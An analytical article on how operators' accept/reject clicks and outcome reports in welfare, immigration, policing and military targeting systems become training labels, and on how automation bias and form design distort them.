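# How operators' judgements become training data for automated targeting

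## From a frontline judgement to a training label

A targeting model is a computer model that scores or flags people, places or objects so that an organisation can choose whom or what to act on. Armed forces use such models to find possible targets in surveillance data, and police forces use them to decide where to send patrols. Immigration authorities use them to rank cases for enforcement, welfare departments to pick out claims that may be fraudulent, and customs services to choose which containers to open. In most of these settings, a human operator decides whether to act on the model's output. The operator may be an analyst, a drone pilot, a police officer or a caseworker. The operator accepts a recommendation, rejects or corrects it, or acts on it and reports what happened.

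If the software stores operators' answers, the organisation can use them to train the next version of the model. A click that decides one case may then also serve as an example of a correct answer for the model that ranks later cases. Small design choices in forms, databases and training scripts determine how much of the operator's judgement the label records.

### Scores, thresholds and labels

Developers train a model of this kind on a large set of past cases. Each case has recorded facts and a label, the recorded answer that the model should reproduce, such as "fraud" or "not fraud", "tank" or "not a tank". Training means adjusting the model's internal numbers until its answers on the past cases come close to the labels. The trained model then gives each new case a score, often a number between 0 and 1 that developers treat as a probability. The organisation sets a threshold, and the software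 flags every case that scores above it. Retraining means training the model again on data that include records made since the last version.

This procedure does not check whether the labels are correct. If they are systematically wrong, the model will reproduce the error, and a test against labels from the same source will count those errors as correct answers.

One of the better-documented examples comes from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). People who claim Universal Credit, the main British benefit for those on low incomes, can ask for an advance on their first payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record of December 2025, describes a classifier that estimates how likely a request is to be fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who approves or declines them.

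Precision is the share of a model's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that the model flags. Suppose 10,000 containers pass through a port and 100 of them hold contraband. With the threshold at 0.7, the model flags 200 containers, of which 60 hold contraband. Precision is 60 out of 200, or 30%, and recall is 60 out of 100, or 60%. If the port lowers the threshold to 0.5, the model might flag 500 containers and catch 80 of the 100, which would raise recall to 80% but lower precision to 16%.

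Setting the threshold therefore means choosing which errors to tolerate. Low precision leads to wasted searches in a port, but its consequences in war are much worse. Noah Sylvia warns in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, that a low threshold could produce an effectively indiscriminate campaign against a population.

Precision is also far easier to measure than recall. Inspectors can open the 200 flagged containers and count how many were flagged correctly. To measure recall, they would also need to know what was in the 9,800 containers that nobody opened. The usual way to estimate that is a random check, which examines cases chosen by chance rather than by the model's score.

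### One container, six steps

Take one invented container at this port. The importer is new and has declared ceramic tiles.

1. The model flags the container. It scores 0.81, above the threshold of 0.7. Everything about the shipment that has no field in the database (a rumour about the haulier, say) has already dropped out. If the software passes on only the flag, the difference between 0.81 and 0.99 goes too. A container that scores 0.69 goes through, and unless some other check catches it nobody will ever make a judgement about it.

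2. An inspector sees the flag. What she finds on her screen shapes what her answer will mean. If she sees the score, her opinion is partly the model's opinion returned to it. DWP tries to prevent this: its employees receive no risk rating and do not learn that the model made the referral, and the department mixes in requests from a control group. The precaution probably has a cost, since an employee who does not know what the model produced cannot point out where it went wrong.

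3. The inspector answers. She finds the paperwork slightly odd and would put the chance of contraband at one in four. An inspection bay is free, so she clicks "accept". The record will be identical to that of a colleague who was certain. Had the bay been full she might have clicked "reject", and the record would have looked like a finding that the model was mistaken.

4. Action follows, or it does not. The container may leave the port before anyone reaches it. Acceptance and action come apart in real systems as well. The UK Home Office has a tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases), which recommends to staff the next action to consider in an immigration case. According to Privacy International (2025), a campaign group that has filed a complaint about the tool, the Home Office told the regulator that accepting a recommendation does not mean the action will take place, because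 staff must still enter it in the main casework system. An analyst who treated every acceptance in such a system as an enforcement action would overcount.

5. Someone stores a record. At the port the search team opens the container and finds no contraband, only some television sets that the importer had failed to declare. The team's form has a menu, and the nearest entry is "irregularity found". A month later the importer produces papers showing that the sets were properly declared on another form, but that correction goes into the appeals database. Records can also vanish. In the documentation of Roboflow, a company that sells image-recognition software to industry, deleting a wrong verdict removes every verdict that the same person left on that event, although an audit log keeps a note of the deletion.

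6. The record enters the next training set, if someone lets it in. A data team has to decide which records count and how to turn each one into a label. Roboflow's customers do this by hand: a reviewer goes through the images that have feedback and adds each to the training data, sends it for further annotation, rejects it or postpones it. Other teams write a rule. In *ARMS*, a study of payment fraud at two online merchants, the researchers left automatically declined transactions out of the training data because *ARMS* (2020) treats them as the start of a feedback loop. At the port the rule is that "irregularity found" counts as a positive case.

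The container of tiles and televisions becomes an example of contraband in the training data, even though the inspector thought contraband unlikely, the search team found none, and the importer had declared everything. Everyone was honest and careful, and filled in the form as accurately as it allowed.

### Review labels and outcome labels

The port's data team could have used either a review label or an outcome label. A review label records whether the operator accepted, rejected or corrected a recommendation, in this case the inspector's "accept". An outcome label records what someone reported after action, in this case "irregularity found". Arrests, confirmed frauds and a drone unit's report of a hit (which in Ukraine also earns the unit points) are outcome labels too.

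Review labels take little time or money to collect, and an organisation can have one for every case an operator looks at. But they record whether the operator agreed with the model, and that judgement is only as good as the evidence the operator had. Outcome labels usually rest on more evidence, but they arrive later and exist only for cases where someone acted. Statisticians call labels with this limitation selective. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of hiring software, which gets feedback only on the people the employer hired.

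In practice the line between the two kinds can be hard to find. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a referral as correct if a human decision maker then refused payment, and it describes those requests as "confirmed to be fraudulent". The refusal is one employee's decision on the information available at the time. By the definitions above it is closer to a review label, under a name that suggests an outcome. (It is still a better review label than most, given that the employee does not see the score.)

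Public accounts of what DWP trained the model on differ in the same way. The department's transparency record gives "historic Advances outcome data" as the target. UKAuthority, a trade publication summarising a National Audit Office report, lists "historical claimant data and fraud referrals" as the training data. The barristers' magazine Counsel refers to data about past fraudulent claims. A referral records a suspicion, a refusal records a decision, and a fraudulent claim is something the claimant did. These phrases may all describe the same database column, and an outsider cannot tell which is accurate.

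### What organisations do with the answers

An organisation can retrain the model on operators' feedback, use the feedback to move the threshold or measure the model's performance, or simply store it. The operator clicks the same button in each case and may not know which will follow.

Only retraining changes how the model scores cases. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) identifies a model feedback loop only where the data that become available for retraining or validation depend on the decisions taken. If a port retrained its model solely on containers that inspectors had opened at random, the model would change, but there would be no such loop because its earlier flags would not have shaped the data. DWP's system does appear to have a feedback loop. The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) shows the process as six steps, the last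 of which returns the outcome of the human review to the algorithm.

Moving a threshold is a smaller change. If inspectors reject most flags, the port can raise the threshold from 0.7 to 0.85 and send them fewer. The tile container keeps its score of 0.81 and its rank, but nobody inspects it now. A threshold can therefore indirectly alter later training data, because it determines which cases get labels.

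Measuring performance does not change the model, at least at first. DWP sends employees a random sample of requests that the model rated low risk, to check for missed fraud, and combines it with a random sample of high-risk requests. It reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective at identifying fraudulent advances as this combined sample. DWP says it mixes the two groups "in equal proportions", but a half-and-half mix could not yield a ratio above 2, because fraud would be as common in half of it as in the requests the model flags. Presumably the department samples both groups at the same rate. The ratio measures relative precision, not the share of all fraud that the model catches.

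Measurement can still lead to retraining. In the same assessment, DWP found that the model referred applicants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but employees refused payment on the older group's referrals at 0.58 times the rate for the younger group. DWP announced that it would retrain the model to reduce such mismatches. This is good evidence that employees' decisions influenced the choice to retrain, but it does not establish which of those decisions go into the new training data.

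Many organisations probably store operators' answers only for audits, appeals and management statistics, which is easy to mistake for training. IPIC, for example, records whether caseworkers accept or reject its recommendations, but it may not use machine learning. The tool was described to the ICO, the British information regulator, as a set of business rules that include or exclude conditions to produce a recommendation. The ICO concluded that IPIC "is not trained", though Privacy International objects that the regulator did not explain this finding. If the ICO is right, a caseworker's rejection cannot retrain the tool, although a manager who reads enough rejections might rewrite a rule. The Home Office says it analyses data from the tool to improve workflow and to inform policy and guidance.

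A model can stay fixed for a year and then be replaced by a version trained on that year's decisions. Ensign and colleagues describe this batch retraining as the usual arrangement in deployed systems, and such a slow loop is enough to produce the effects that matter here. Some critics doubt that "loop" is the right word. *Humanwashing* (2026) accepts it for systems that learn from human feedback, but contends that these are nowhere near deployment in consequential settings, and that deployed decision systems draw inferences from models trained beforehand. The point about prior training is correct, since DWP's model does not change each time an employee refuses an advance, but it does not rule out a loop that runs through periodic retraining.

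### Why organisations want the loop

A model reflects the period its training data came from. As conditions change, even a good model tends to get worse unless someone updates it. Smugglers, for example, switch routes once inspectors start opening containers on the old ones. Researchers call such shifts concept drift, and *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, a 2026 survey, notes that they often degrade a model's predictions. *ARMS* reports drift at both of the merchants it studied and attributes it partly to fraudsters adapting.

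Models also make mistakes that developers did not foresee, and operators are usually the first people able to notice them. An inspector who has opened thirty flagged containers in a week and found only harmless tiles knows about an error that the developers may not discover for months. Discarding that knowledge would be hard to defend, particularly where a false flag can deprive someone of a payment, their liberty or their life.

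Sylvia argues that in military targeting, insights from assessments after a strike should go back into the models that process and analyse intelligence. Without them, he says, a model never improves on its starting ability, keeps repeating its errors and may get worse as conditions change. Writing about nine months into the war in Gaza, he saw no indication that the Israeli military was correcting its models in operational use. He also cautioned that outsiders cannot verify claims about those systems without access to them, so his remark does not prove that no correction took place.

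The argument for collecting feedback is strong, but it assumes that the feedback contains information about the world that did not come from the model. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that this assumption can fail when investigators check only claims the model already suspects, and that updating the model on those claims can lead to inconsistent learning and worse fraud detection.

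### How little is public

The clearest published description of a feedback loop comes from policing. According to Ensign and colleagues, officers using PredPol, a commercial system that forecasts where crime will occur, go each day to the areas with the highest predictions, and the incidents they discover there are added to the system's data.

Welfare comes next, largely because of DWP's disclosures. The department says it retrains the advances model if performance drops significantly or a fairness assessment finds statistical disparities. It withholds the model's architecture, its development data and how it collects and cleans that data, citing a freedom of information exemption. More may emerge from DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), on the model's effectiveness, which Parliament's Public Accounts Committee published this September.

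Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that the Home Office released nothing about how its immigration tool IPIC works until after a year of information requests and a complaint to the regulator. The Home Office argued that migrants could use the details to game the system, and the regulator largely accepted this argument.

The military discloses even less. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, describes how the US military's Maven Smart System moves possible targets into a workflow for commanders. This account shows that people review the system's output, but not what happens to their answers afterwards. The Pentagon also revised its general targeting doctrine in April 2026 without releasing it. The only public version dates from 2018, according to *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a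 Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

Researchers have published methods for deciding what customs should search. *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (2013), for example, develops inspection strategies for problems such as screening containers. Such publications don't show what data any customs service trains its models on, or whether inspectors' reports ever reach those models.

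## Feedback forms and pre-filled categories

An operator's form limits how much of a judgement an organisation can store. Most forms rely on structured feedback fields, such as buttons, tick boxes or menus, which accept only set answers. Data teams like them because a script can turn each answer into a label without anyone reading it. But someone has to choose the possible answers in advance, usually before the difficult cases have turned up.

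### One man, five forms

In a hypothetical case, a drone camera at dusk shows a man walking along a farm track with something long on his shoulder. A targeting model draws a box around him and assigns the category "armed person" with a score of 0.74. The analyst reviewing the box saw him come out of a pump house. She puts the chance that he is carrying a rifle at 30%, a pipe or a hoe at 60%, and something she hasn't thought of at 10%. The picture is too dark to tell, but in two minutes he will be clear of the trees and she could look again.

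If her form has only "accept" and "reject", her doubt goes unrecorded, as the port inspector's did. She will probably reject, and the training data will label the man as certainly unarmed. The rejection also does not show what was wrong. An analyst might reject a box because it surrounds a tree stump, because the man in it is holding a hoe, or because he is holding a rifle but belongs to a friendly unit. In the last case, the model recognised the rifle correctly, and retraining on the rejection would teach it that a man plainly holding a rifle is not armed.

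A menu of objects (rifle, launcher, tool, nothing) separates some of these cases. If the analyst picks "tool", the record shows what she thought the object most likely was, but it still omits her doubt. If the menu's designers wanted to find weapons and listed only weapons, she has to choose "other", as does everyone who has seen a crutch, a fishing rod or a camera tripod. A model can learn little from a category that mixes such different objects.

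With a confidence scale, the analyst can enter 30%, and developers can train a model on that number. A common training rule, cross-entropy, penalises a predicted probability p by −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is the label. The penalty is smallest when p equals y, so a rejection (y = 0) pulls the model's score for similar pictures towards zero, while an answer of 30% (y = 0.3) pulls it towards 0.3. The data team loses this information if it rounds every answer below 50% down to "no". People also use such scales differently, so one analyst may enter 30% where another with the same doubts would enter 10%.

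Asking ten analysts instead of one recovers the 30% from plain buttons only if about three of them click "accept". If all ten think the object is more likely a tool than a rifle, all ten click "reject", and the label is as falsely certain as it was with one analyst.

In a free-text box the analyst can write that the man came from a pump house, that he is probably carrying a pipe, and that someone should look again once he is out of the trees. The record then keeps nearly all of her judgement, including the suggestion to look again, which the other forms had no room for. But very little of it reaches a model that learns from categories, because someone must first read the note and code it. An organisation could use a language model to do this, but the label would then be a second model's interpretation of her judgement. An analyst with forty boxes waiting may well leave no note at all.

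"Cannot tell" comes closest to her view of the picture. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) recommends offering such "in-between" labels, and notes that a team can use them purely to catch difficult cases and work on those separately. The option's value depends on that later work. If the data team drops the undecided cases, the model trains only on pictures that analysts found easy, and nothing in its training discourages it from giving a confident score to the next dark shape on a farm track. If the team counts them as rejections, adding the option achieves nothing.

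Designers can combine these fields. A menu, a confidence scale and an optional note would record most of what the analyst knows, but would take perhaps twenty seconds a case, compared with one second for a button. Over a shift of 500 cases, that is nearly three hours compared with eight minutes, which is probably a large part of why operators so often get buttons.

### Why a pre-filled category survives

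Designers can save more time with a pre-filled category, which is an answer the system enters before the operator has judged the case. The analyst's form would open with "armed person" already selected, and she would change it or move on. If she moves on, the record is the same whether she agreed or wasn't paying attention, unless the software also logs whether she enlarged the picture or touched the menu.

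One reason analysts keep a pre-filled answer is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting value. An analyst who would have put the chance that a person is armed at 30% might say 45% after reading the label "armed person", particularly when the image is unclear and she looks for what the label describes. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence from earlier research that people anchor more on AI suggestions when they have less time to decide.

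A good track record has a similar effect. Psychologists call over-reliance on automated advice automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, according to which people make more such errors with automation that is constantly very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. If nineteen recommendations in twenty are right and each check takes a minute, an operator with other work to do may reasonably stop checking. Her acceptances then add no information to what the model already supplied, so they are useless as training labels.

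The remaining obstacle is the effort of changing an answer. Leaving it alone takes one click or none, but changing it means opening a menu, finding the right entry and, on some forms, typing a reason. Beck and colleagues tested the effect of this extra effort with 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and marked the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had planted the errors, so they knew the right answers. Half the workers who marked a figure incorrect also had to type in the correct one.

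The typing requirement led workers to correct fewer figures and miss more wrong ones. But it also kept some of them from changing figures that were right, and overall accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement (68%) than without it (66%). A regression that controlled for workers' backgrounds, attitudes and time spent found no difference in accuracy. Beck and colleagues emphasise the missed errors in their abstract, which is the right emphasis for targeting, though average accuracy doesn't show them. Four of the seven suggestions used to score each worker were wrong. If most suggestions were right, reluctance to correct would raise average accuracy more, because there would be more right answers to protect, but workers would still miss a larger share of the wrong ones. An organisation that judged its form by average accuracy could easily choose the one that lets through more wrong targets.

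The kind of error mattered far more than the typing. Workers caught 82% of the figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules to spot. A military analyst may likewise be good at noticing that a box surrounds a tree stump and much worse at noticing that a man inside one does not meet the definition of a combatant. She would then accept the model's conceptual errors along with its correct detections.

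Workers who distrusted AI also caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers had no measurable effect, and neither did showing workers three wrong suggestions at the start. If the same holds for operators, a label depends partly on who was on shift, and seeing early mistakes may not be enough to make operators careful.

### What suggestions do to the labels

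Every worker in that experiment saw suggestions, so it cannot show what people would have answered without them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, compared answers given with and without suggestions, using 410 online workers and over 7,000 annotations. The main task was to tag 200 quotations from community conversations in New York with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people tagged each quotation, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw tags from GPT-4, a language model, either as a line of text or as answers already highlighted on the form.

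Without suggestions, the overlap between the crowd's tags and the model's was 40%. With suggestions, it rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the form presented them. Full agreement among the five people rose from 8% without help to 38% with pre-highlighted answers. One theme, basing decisions on data, appeared in 4 quotations when people worked alone and in 19 when they saw GPT-4's tags as text.

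The researchers then used the crowd's tags to grade the model by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the tags of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the tags of people who had seen its suggestions, although its answers were identical in both tests. A defence ministry that tested its targeting model against reviewed recommendations could get a similar rise in score without changing the model.

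Workers who saw suggestions were not faster, although they also had an extra question to answer, which slightly blurs the comparison. In most of the assisted groups, people reported more confidence in their answers, so a high figure entered on the confidence scale described earlier may partly reflect the suggestion that came before it. The themes were also a matter of interpretation, so the experiment had no answer key, and GPT-4's suggestions may sometimes have helped people notice a theme they had overlooked. Whether a man is carrying a rifle is a matter of fact, but an analyst who can't tell from a dark picture may be just as easy to sway.

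In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked 169 psychology students to classify invented tissue samples as diseased or healthy according to which of two colours predominated, so the right answer was in plain view. About half the students saw advice from a fictitious AI, which was right on 50 samples and wrong on all ten that had a particular 40/60 mix of colours. Students with advice misclassified an average of 2.21 of those ten, compared with 0.69 for students without it, but they still overruled the AI on most of its errors. Individual results varied widely, which suggests that some students followed the AI much of the time while many hardly ever did.

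In a second experiment with 199 people, the assisted group classified 60 samples with the AI's advice and then 25 without it. They kept making the AI's errors after the advice stopped. If an organisation switches off its model's suggestions for a week to collect independent labels, those labels may still contain the model's errors if the operators have spent the previous year working with it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a later study with the same kind of task, found that a warning reduces how much of an AI's bias people acquire. Warnings are easy to give, but a single warning that works for students on a short task may wear off over months of routine work.

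Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied a longer chain, in which an AI system was trained on people's judgements and other people then worked with it. Participants judged whether groups of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, and the first participants' answers had a small bias. The bias grew when an AI system was in the chain, but not when the researchers used people in its place. In the human-only version, participants saw other people's answers to 100 groups of faces and then judged new groups themselves. They called 54.8% of the new groups more sad, a bias no larger than that of the first participants.

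None of these participants was a soldier, and soldiers may behave differently. The closest evidence comes from an experiment built around a hypothetical military task. Respondents identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn first ran it on 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). In May 2025 the researchers repeated it with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Kahn and colleagues found that the cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated.

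This is mildly reassuring, but the cadets were volunteers, fewer than half of those invited took part, and the survey took only about twelve minutes. An analyst on her fifth night shift works under different conditions. The experimental form was also better than many real ones because respondents answered before they saw the advice, so researchers could see when they changed their minds. With a pre-filled category, there is no first answer to compare with the final one.

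Operators can also be too sceptical. Kahn and colleagues cite the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes, who shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. A feedback form would have recorded that rejection as a correction.

There is a reasonable case for showing operators suggestions. Beck and colleagues report in their review that people working with AI systems have done well at annotating text and extracting medical information. They write that reviewing suggested labels can take less time and money than labelling from scratch and can be more accurate than using the AI alone. They add that some studies measured quality by how often annotators agreed, and people who have all seen the same suggestion will tend to agree whether or not it is right.

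The most important finding for retraining is that errors are more systematic, and less random, when people correct suggested labels than when they label unaided (Fort and Sagot, 2010, cited in the same review). Unlike systematic errors, random errors partly cancel out over thousands of cases. So suggestions might reduce the number of wrong labels but make it harder for an organisation to find out where its model is wrong.

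### "Accept, accept, accept"

The best-known description of military operators accepting a system's suggestions without reading them comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and author of a 2026 book on Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for using AI in targeting. In an interview summarised in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), she described an army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but changed his mind. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared on his screen, with little information about why the software had flagged them.

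This is a secondhand account of one soldier's experience, and it does not include how many of his acceptances were wrong. A companion summary, GZERO Media's *Inside the Pentagon's AI war machine*, claims more broadly that operators increasingly accept targets in this way, but it also gives no figures. Accepting a target in the Maven Smart System does not launch a strike. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a workflow that runs from intelligence analysts to decision-makers to firing units, and then back to analysts who examine the damage. Later reviewers may catch an early mistake, but they see that a colleague has already accepted the target, which also suggests to them that it is valid.

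The pace would make careful reading difficult for anyone. According to GZERO Media, the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 a day afterwards. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that US Central Command credits AI with cutting some processes from hours or days to as little as seconds. Probasco reports that the Army wants units to make 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. The 18th Airborne Corps, the Army unit that did much to develop the system, had roughly 20 people in its targeting cell. If 20 people split those decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

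It is less clear what happens to the soldiers' answers. Probasco and her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors in 2023 and early 2024 and watched one of the corps's development exercises. Development ran in 90-day cycles of building, testing, feedback and release. Engineers from the software companies sat beside soldiers, taught them the system and collected their opinions of its features. Once, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it across different conditions. At other times, operators noticed that algorithms had become less accurate and switched them off.

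Soldiers' corrections reached Maven's developers, but the documented route is conversation. Conversation can convey much more than a button can, because a soldier can tell an engineer that the trouble starts when it snows. Probasco does not specify whether the developers retrained the weather-affected algorithm or adjusted it in some other way. Feedback could also change which model the soldiers used, since the main contractor drew on it when deciding which companies to bring in. The system can also store assessments of battle damage, but Probasco does not report that anyone used those assessments, or soldiers' clicks on "accept", as training labels.

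Official statements add little. Lyngaas reports that a Pentagon official told CNN the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool. That addresses only who is accountable. ExecutiveGov describes a separate Army project on target recognition for drones. Engineers used soldiers' feedback to refine the technology and trained the models on images of relevant targets from varied environments, but the article doesn't report that the soldiers supplied the labels.

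Maven has also outgrown the arrangement that Probasco observed. The Pentagon decided in 2026 to make the system a formal program of record, according to CSET's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026). Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands that October. Engineers can sit beside the soldiers of one corps during an exercise, but hardly beside every user in several services. Developers may therefore rely more on logged clicks as the number of users grows, though no public source confirms that they do.

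### The arithmetic of unread acceptance

Suppose an organisation did treat acceptances as labels, and its operators usually behaved like Manson's targeter. Of 1,000 recommendations, they accept 800 unread and judge the other 200 correctly. Suppose also that 70% of the recommendations in each group are right.

Operators accept all 800 recommendations they don't read, of which 560 are right and 240 are wrong. They read the other 200, accepting the 140 right ones and rejecting the 60 wrong ones. The records show 940 acceptances, a rate of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 94%. About a quarter of these "confirmed" cases, 240 in all, are wrong. A manager who took the acceptance rate as the model's precision would put that precision at 94% when it was 70%.

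Changes in the model's quality also become hard to detect. If precision fell from 70% to 50%, the recorded acceptance rate would fall only from 94% to 90%, because four-fifths of the answers do not depend on the cases.

Retraining on these records would make the errors worse. Suppose the 300 wrong recommendations all concerned men carrying farm tools. The training data would label 240 of them "armed" and 60 "not armed". Under the cross-entropy rule, training on these cases alone would pull the score for such a man towards 240 out of 300, or 0.8. That is higher than the 0.74 that the man on the farm track scored before anyone gave feedback.

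The same acceptance rate is compatible with very different models. Write u for the share of recommendations that operators accept unread and p for the model's true precision. The recorded acceptance rate is u + (1 − u)p, so an organisation that knows only the 94% cannot work out p. On the same assumptions as before, all of the following combinations produce it:

| Accepted unread | True precision | Wrong cases among those accepted |
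|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94% | 0% |
| 50% | 88% | 6% |
| 80% | 70% | 26% |
| 90% | 40% | 57% |

Real operators would do worse than these assumptions in some ways and better in others. They would miss some of the wrong recommendations they read. If they caught only 78% of them, about the rate at which Vicente and Matute's assisted students resisted the AI's errors, the share of accepted cases that were wrong would rise only slightly, to about 27%, because nearly all the accepted errors are in cases nobody reads. But good operators probably choose what to read. If they picked out doubtful-looking cases well enough that the 200 they read contained half the errors, acceptance would drop to 85%, and about 18% of the accepted cases would be wrong.

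An organisation needs an estimate of u to calculate precision from the acceptance rate. Response times give a rough estimate, since nobody can examine a picture in half a second, but a longer pause is weak evidence that someone did. Beck and colleagues found that workers spent almost the same time on wrong suggestions as on right ones, 54 seconds against 55. A better method is to plant recommendations known to be wrong and count how many the operators accept. If operators accept 80% of the planted errors and 94% of everything else, and they judge correctly whatever they read, then u is 0.8 and precision is (0.94 − 0.8) ÷ 0.2, or 70%. No commander would want false targets in a live queue, so the military would have to run this test in exercises, where operators may well read more carefully than they do in a war.

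## Outcome labels: what a hit, an arrest or a confirmed fraud shows

An organisation that distrusts its operators' clicks can train its model on what happened after they acted. A burnt-out vehicle is often better evidence than an analyst's "accept". But an outcome report usually describes how the action went, while the training label must record what the target was.

### Three claims in one label

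Suppose a targeting model flags a vehicle behind the front line as a "military truck". An operator accepts the flag, a drone hits the vehicle, and the unit reports it "destroyed". The report shows that the strike worked, but not that the vehicle was a military truck or that the strike was justified.

If the people inside were civilians, the unit still reports "destroyed", whether or not the model identified the vehicle correctly. If they were farmers in a farm lorry, the model misidentified the vehicle. If they were a family fleeing in a truck that an army had abandoned, the model was right about the truck, and the mistake was to assume that soldiers were in it.

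| Vehicle | Military truck? | Did the strike work? | Was it justified? | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army truck carrying shells | Yes | Yes | Yes | Destroyed |
| Army truck that got away | Yes | No | Yes | Missed |
| Abandoned army truck carrying a family | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Destroyed |
| Farm lorry carrying farmers | No | Yes | Doubtful | Destroyed |

The last two rows are marked "doubtful" because the answer depends partly on what the operator could have known at the time. The decision to strike can be reasonable even if the strike kills the wrong people.

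If a data team turns "destroyed" into 1 and "missed" into 0 to train a model to recognise military trucks, a military truck that escapes and a farm lorry that is destroyed both get the wrong label. These errors may not cancel out. Suppose the model flags 70 military trucks and 30 farm lorries. The military trucks carry jammers, so drones destroy only 35 of them, but they destroy 27 of the unprotected lorries. Retraining on these reports would pull the score for military trucks towards 0.5 and the score for farm lorries towards 0.9. The new model would rank farm lorries as better targets because its training labels reflect how easy each vehicle is to hit.

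Arrests and fraud findings also merge separate claims. Police might visit a flagged address to look for stolen goods, find none, and arrest a man there over an unpaid fine. The visit led to an arrest, but the model was wrong about the goods. A welfare office might stop a payment because the claimant did not answer a letter, then record the case as fraud. A "confirmed" fraud may mean only that an employee refused to pay, as DWP's cases showed.

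A database could hold the three answers in separate fields, but they arrive at different times and from different people. A pilot knows within seconds whether the drone hit something. Investigators may take years to find out who was inside, if anyone investigates.

### How Ukraine scores a strike

Ukraine has described its outcome records in unusual detail because it uses them to reward its drone units. Under the Army of Drones Bonus scheme, or ePoints, units earn points for killing or seriously wounding Russian soldiers and for damaging or destroying Russian equipment. They exchange the points for more equipment.

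The scheme requires at least two supporting videos for each claim. An attack drone's own footage stops when the drone explodes, so it seldom shows the result. The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* describes a claim by the Spartan Brigade, a National Guard unit, in which a surveillance drone filmed the soldier's body after the attack. Troops upload the videos to DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' battlefield management system, which combines drone feeds, satellite data and reports from the front into one shared picture. According to Averre (2026), in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*, specialists at Brave1, the government's defence technology programme, then verify the results.

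The BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* describes a meeting with some of these analysts in Kyiv. They label strikes "hit" or "destroyed", which earn different numbers of points. Averre explains that a "hit" means the drone struck its designated target, which may have survived. At the time of the BBC report, a destroyed tank earned 40 points and a damaged one 20, while a multiple rocket launcher earned up to 50. Capturing a soldier earned ten times as many points as killing one, because Ukraine can exchange prisoners.

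Units spend their points on the Brave1 Market, a government website with more than 1,600 products. They order directly from manufacturers, and the Defence Ministry pays. Censor.NET's *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* (2026) reports that units had ordered equipment worth 14 billion hryvnias during the year, and that about 95% of drone units had joined. Equipment bought with points supplements regular supplies, so a unit that fails to document its strikes gets no extra drones.

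The government changes the values as the war changes. A Russian soldier was once worth 2 points, then 6, and Mykhailo Fedorov, now the defence minister, wrote in 2025 that an infantryman was worth 12. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who runs Brave1, told The Washington Post that Russian forces had pulled their equipment back from the front and relied more on small groups of infantry. Enemy drone pilots are worth twice as much as infantrymen. The current values are classified, so outsiders learn of a change only when an official mentions it.

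The number of recorded strikes has grown quickly. Drones struck nearly 820,000 targets in 2025, according to the President of Ukraine (2026). By November 2026 the Defence Ministry claimed more than 2 million for that year, with the monthly count rising from about 105,800 in January to 257,264 in October, or about 8,300 a day. If each claim took five minutes to check, analysts would have needed about 690 hours a day for October's strikes, not including the claims they rejected. Analysts with that many claims to check have some of the same reasons to hurry as the operators whose work they are checking.

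### Which footage trains which models

Ukrainian officials say plainly that battlefield footage trains AI models. They are less clear about which footage and which labels.

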